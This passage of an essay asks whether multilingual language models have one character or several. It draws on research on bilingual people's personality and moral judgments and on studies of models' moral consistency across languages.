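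The lower agreeableness scores in Spanish were puzzling, because Mexican culture prizes *simpatía*, a friendly and polite manner that avoids conflict. In *Paradox lost*, Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and Pennebaker (2008) compared bilinguals' self-ratings with their behavior in a social task, in both languages. They concluded that simpatía also calls for modesty, which leads people to rate themselves as less agreeable. So people who score lower in Spanish aren't necessarily less agreeable. Models may have learned similar conventions for describing oneself, which is another reason to distrust their personality scores.

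A later study, *Hablo Inglés y Español* (Rodríguez-Arauz, Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues, 2017), used written self-descriptions instead of a questionnaire. In it, 193 Mexican-American bilinguals described their personality for 15 minutes in one language, and again in the other about a week later. One student wrote in English about her dedication to learning and good grades. In Spanish, she wrote about being a faithful daughter, girlfriend and friend. Both descriptions can be true of her, and the language affected which one she thought to give.

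### Moral dilemmas in a foreign language

In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave people a dilemma in which a small train is about to kill five people. The only way to save them is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. In one experiment with 317 people, 20% chose to push him when they read the dilemma in their native language and 33% when they read it in a foreign one. In another, with 725 people, the figures were 18% and 44%.

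The second experiment included native Spanish speakers and native English speakers, so it could separate the effect of using a foreign language from the effect of a particular culture. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose to push the man.

| | Dilemma in Spanish | Dilemma in English |
|---|---|---|
| Native Spanish speakers | 19% | 47% |
| Native English speakers | 40% | 18% |

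Each group chose to push the man more often in its foreign language. If Spanish had brought collectivist values to mind, both groups should have done so more often in Spanish. A similar experiment could compare a model trained mostly on English with one trained mostly on Chinese. If both models' answers shifted in the same direction in Chinese, the content of Chinese text would be a likely cause. If they shifted in opposite directions, each model might just be behaving differently in its weaker language. The openness scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 moved in opposite directions.

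Costa and colleagues attribute the effect to weaker emotions in a foreign language. They also gave people a less emotional dilemma, in which pulling a switch diverts the train toward one man. About 80% chose to pull the switch in either language, so people weren't answering at random in the foreign language. In the footbridge dilemma, the effect was larger among less proficient speakers (32 percentage points) than among more proficient ones (20 points).

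Other researchers doubt that emotion is the main cause. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, reproduced the footbridge result but found that emotions weakened in both dilemmas and did not account for the change in judgment. They suggest that a foreign language makes social and moral norms harder to access. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* found that people also judge less by fixed moral rules in regional languages, even though speakers learn these languages in infancy and earlier research on Venetian found emotional responses as strong as in Italian.

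The effect has shrunk in later research. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 experiments. Nearly 85% of the experiments that tested people with intermediate skill in the foreign language on dilemmas involving direct physical force found the effect, but results for highly proficient speakers were inconsistent. *Meanness trumps language* found no effect in people who had learned both languages early. A meta-analysis cited in *Beyond Trolleyology* found an effect only for dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, and even that fell below the usual threshold for a small effect.

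*The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) reports two studies that found no effect of using a foreign language on people's moral decisions. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which prevents them from choosing the most favorable analysis afterward. But in the first study, people using a foreign language took longer to decide, felt less sure of their answers and reversed them more often. That looks like one set of values applied with less confidence, the human equivalent of the uneven-training reading.

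### Where the comparison fails

The research on bilinguals shows that different answers in two languages don't prove there are two people. But we have other reasons to count a bilingual as one person. The student who described herself twice has one body, one family and one past. If she makes a promise in Spanish, she remembers it in English and is still bound by it. If a friend points out that her two descriptions conflict, she can explain how they fit together or change her mind, and the change lasts.

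A model usually starts each conversation with no record of the others, so what it told someone in Hindi doesn't influence what it tells the next person in Russian. Its languages are still connected, because they share parameters and, as the experiments on transfer show, much of the effect of training in one language carries over to others.

The differences may not have comparable causes in people and models either. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposed explanation that people recall emotions and experiences more easily in the language in which they had them. A native language may therefore bring back religious and moral lessons from childhood. A model had no childhood, although it learned each language from text written by people who grew up with that language.

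The argument from bilinguals also needs more support, because one person can produce several characters, as an actor does when playing both a saint and a murderer. A single set of parameters can do the same. To decide whether a model has more than one character, we need criteria that don't depend on a body or a memory. Three criteria for a single character are that the model keeps the same firm commitments in every language, even if its manner changes, that it resembles itself across languages more than it resembles other models, and that it reaches a settled answer when shown its own conflicting replies.

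### The same firm commitments

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, up to 105 short moral stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The stories ranged from acceptable behavior to clear violations, and all eight models condemned the violations in every language. They therefore meet the first criterion in these high- and medium-resource languages. The evidence is weak, however, because the models also agreed with one another, as eight different characters with ordinary morals would.

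Some models fail this criterion in low-resource languages. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, refused far fewer harmful requests in Yorùbá than in English. But in Yorùbá it also hardly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, which suggests that it didn't understand them well. A person who answers a question badly because they misunderstood it hasn't given up a commitment, so the criterion only makes sense for requests that the model understands.

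A model may also keep its commitments but weigh them differently in another language. *One Model, Many Morals* tested 13 open models on dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had judged. The models matched the speakers' majority judgment best in English, with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.75, and worst in Hindi, with 0.32. In its written reasoning, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, mainly weighed consequences in five languages but appealed most often to duty in Hindi.

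That could indicate a separate, more traditional Hindi character. The same researchers note that an emphasis on duty fits earlier findings about South Asian values. But if Hindi made the models take on the character of a typical Hindi speaker, their judgments should have matched Hindi speakers' judgments better than they did. The low score suggests that the models either made errors or took on a character unlike the typical Hindi speaker.

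### More like itself than like other models

Huang and colleagues also tested the second criterion. For each model and language, they made a profile of how strongly the model condemned the act in each story, which gave 48 profiles. They then removed what the models had in common:

$$r_{m,\ell}(i) = s_{m,\ell}(i) - \bar{s}_{\ell}(i) - c_{m,\ell}$$

Here $s_{m,\ell}(i)$ is the share of model $m$'s answers in language $\ell$ that condemn the act in story $i$, and $\bar{s}_{\ell}(i)$ is the average share for all eight models in that language. The last term, $c_{m,\ell}$, is how much stricter or more lenient the model is than average across all the stories. Suppose a model condemns an act in 90% of its Japanese answers, the average model does so in 60%, and this model is generally 10 points stricter than average. The remaining 20 points, or 0.2, are specific to this model's answers about this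 story.

The models chose between two lettered statements, such as "I support what Elsa did" and "I oppose what Elsa did". For 39 of the 48 profiles of their answers, the most similar other profile belonged to the same model in another language, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

Subtracting the average for each language favors this result because it removes any change that all the models share, such as becoming more lenient in Chinese. Without the subtraction, the closest profile still came from the same model in 25 cases when Huang and colleagues compared profiles by correlation, and in 30 when they compared them by the average difference between scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model's judgment of a story differed by an average of 0.10 between languages, while the judgments of two models using the same language differed by an average of 0.15.

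The match was much weaker when the models answered in a sentence of their own, as they would in ordinary conversation. Only 15 of the 48 profiles were then closest to the same model in another language. This may be because 81% of these scores were at one end of the scale, compared with 49% for the lettered statements, which left fewer small differences to tell the models apart.

Some models are also more consistent across languages than others. After the subtraction, GPT-6.1 sol's profiles in different languages correlated at 0.69 to 0.97, while Qwen3.8-27B's correlated at 0.14 to 0.50. The models differed more on the Swiss referendum questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* reports that GPT-5.4 almost always gave the same answer in all four languages, but Mistral's model voted yes on 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh. Mistral's model refused 42% of the Romansh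 questions, and counting those refusals as "no" would lower the 82% to about 48%.

Meeting this criterion does not prove that a model has a single character. A model could have the same recognizable habits in several characters, just as an actor may have the same accent in every role. Huang and colleagues caution that their result does not show that a model has an inner state independent of language.

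Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent conflicts between languages are only differences in the use of "yes". Asked "Do you not agree?", a Japanese speaker who disagrees may say *hai* ("yes"), meaning "yes, I do not agree". When models were asked negative questions like this and had to begin with yes or no, the usual interpretation of that word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of answers, compared with 3.3% for plain questions. A researcher who counted only the first word could easily conclude that a model has two characters when it had made the same judgment in both languages.

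### Asking a model to settle the conflict

The third criterion is closest to what we expect of a person, but the evidence on it is limited. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025), Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues tested four chatbots in 2024 on what it means to know how to do something. Suppose someone who has never skied learns about it from books and videos. In an earlier survey, 68% of Japanese speakers and 19% of English speakers said that this person knows how to ski. The pattern reversed for someone who gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. In that case, 17% of Japanese speakers and 79% of English speakers said that the person knows how.

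Some chatbots also gave different answers in the two languages. Microsoft's Copilot said in all five English trials that the singer knew how to sing and denied it in all five Japanese ones. The researchers then pointed out the conflict to the chatbots and asked, "What is your real answer?" Copilot acknowledged the inconsistency but resolved it differently in different conversations. Google's Gemini sometimes defended both answers, though its reasons were inconsistent or missed the point.

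So neither chatbot had one settled answer across languages. But ChatGPT and Claude 3 also failed to settle on an answer when two replies in the same language conflicted. If such inconsistency implied two characters, a model would have several in English alone. More likely, these chatbots had no firm view on the subject. Asking for their "real answer" may also have implied that they had made a mistake.

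Skiing is a poor test of values. The English and Japanese expressions may mean different things, in which case both answers are correct. No published study seems to have challenged current models in the same way about work, family duty or abortion. A good test would show a model its own English and Hindi replies in translation, without naming the languages, and ask which it endorses. The model would meet the criterion if it chose the same reply in many separate conversations, regardless of their language.

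Even then, the reply a model picks as its own might not reveal much about the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said about their own behavior with what they did. When the models had seen the specific test questions, the other models' combined answers predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own answer did. So a model asked which reply is really its own may describe how a typical assistant would answer. Researchers would have to check whether it then acts on its choice in both languages.

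### Why matching answers wouldn't be enough

A model could pass all these tests and still have a separate character for each language. If a hotel chain gives its receptionists in Cairo, Delhi and Berlin the same handbook, a guest may get the same answers from three different people. Developers could similarly train a separate character in each language to follow the same rules.

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes a method for training a model to answer questions about culture consistently across languages. When its answers differ, the method trains it toward their consensus, without treating English as the standard. Matching answers after this training could come from a single assistant or from several that had learned to agree. Further training in a single language could show which is the case, because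 separate assistants would keep answering as before in the other languages.

### Should values vary with the language?

Whether a model has one character or several doesn't settle whether differences between its answers in two languages are a fault. A model with one character could have good reasons to adapt its answers to local customs. Consistent answers aren't necessarily right either, since a model with several characters could give the same wrong answer in every language.

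*One Model, Many Morals* calls for training that takes more account of different communities' values. The consensus method instead treats variation between languages as an inconsistency to correct. *LLMs and Cultural Values* takes no side, noting that variation can bring a model closer to local opinion but makes it less consistent. Mizumoto and colleagues think companies may already have made different choices. ChatGPT and Copilot both ran on GPT-4o, but ChatGPT's answers mostly agreed across languages, while Copilot's more often followed local usage. The difference could also be a side effect of training for other purposes.

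Piper defends giving the same answers everywhere. Piper thinks a model is right to answer that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son does, and sees no reason to make it sexist for people who disagree, who are free in Piper's view to train their own. Piper also values a "shared reality" in which people who speak different languages can get the same account of the world, but acknowledges that no society's perspective is neutral, including that of the United States.

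Anthropic has not decided how Claude's values should vary by language. Its constitution for Claude describes values such as warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't address this question. The company says deciding it would require understanding and weighing the views of the people who speak each language.

Variation between languages is easiest to justify in tone. Languages have different conventions for politeness, praise and modesty, and a reply that ignores them can sound rude or cold. But a kinder reply should still include the same information, such as a flaw in the user's business plan.

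Piper's argument is persuasive on equal education, where the alternative is to tell some girls that they deserve less. It is weaker on contested values, such as whether work should come before leisure, because reasonable people disagree and a uniform answer would mostly spread one culture's habits. But varying the answer by language is also a problem, because language is a poor guide to what a user believes. Arabic speakers, for example, live in many countries and disagree with one another. Where a government controls the press, the "local values" in the training text may also be partly the government's. A model could avoid some of these problems by explaining the main positions in every language and adapting its advice to what users say about themselves.

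There is little reason for safety limits to vary by language, because instructions for making a poison are as dangerous in Yorùbá as in English. Applying the same limit in every language may still require different knowledge, such as the local names of drugs. This reasoning does not extend to refusals to criticize a government, even when a developer calls them a safety measure, because people disagree about whether such a limit should exist at all.
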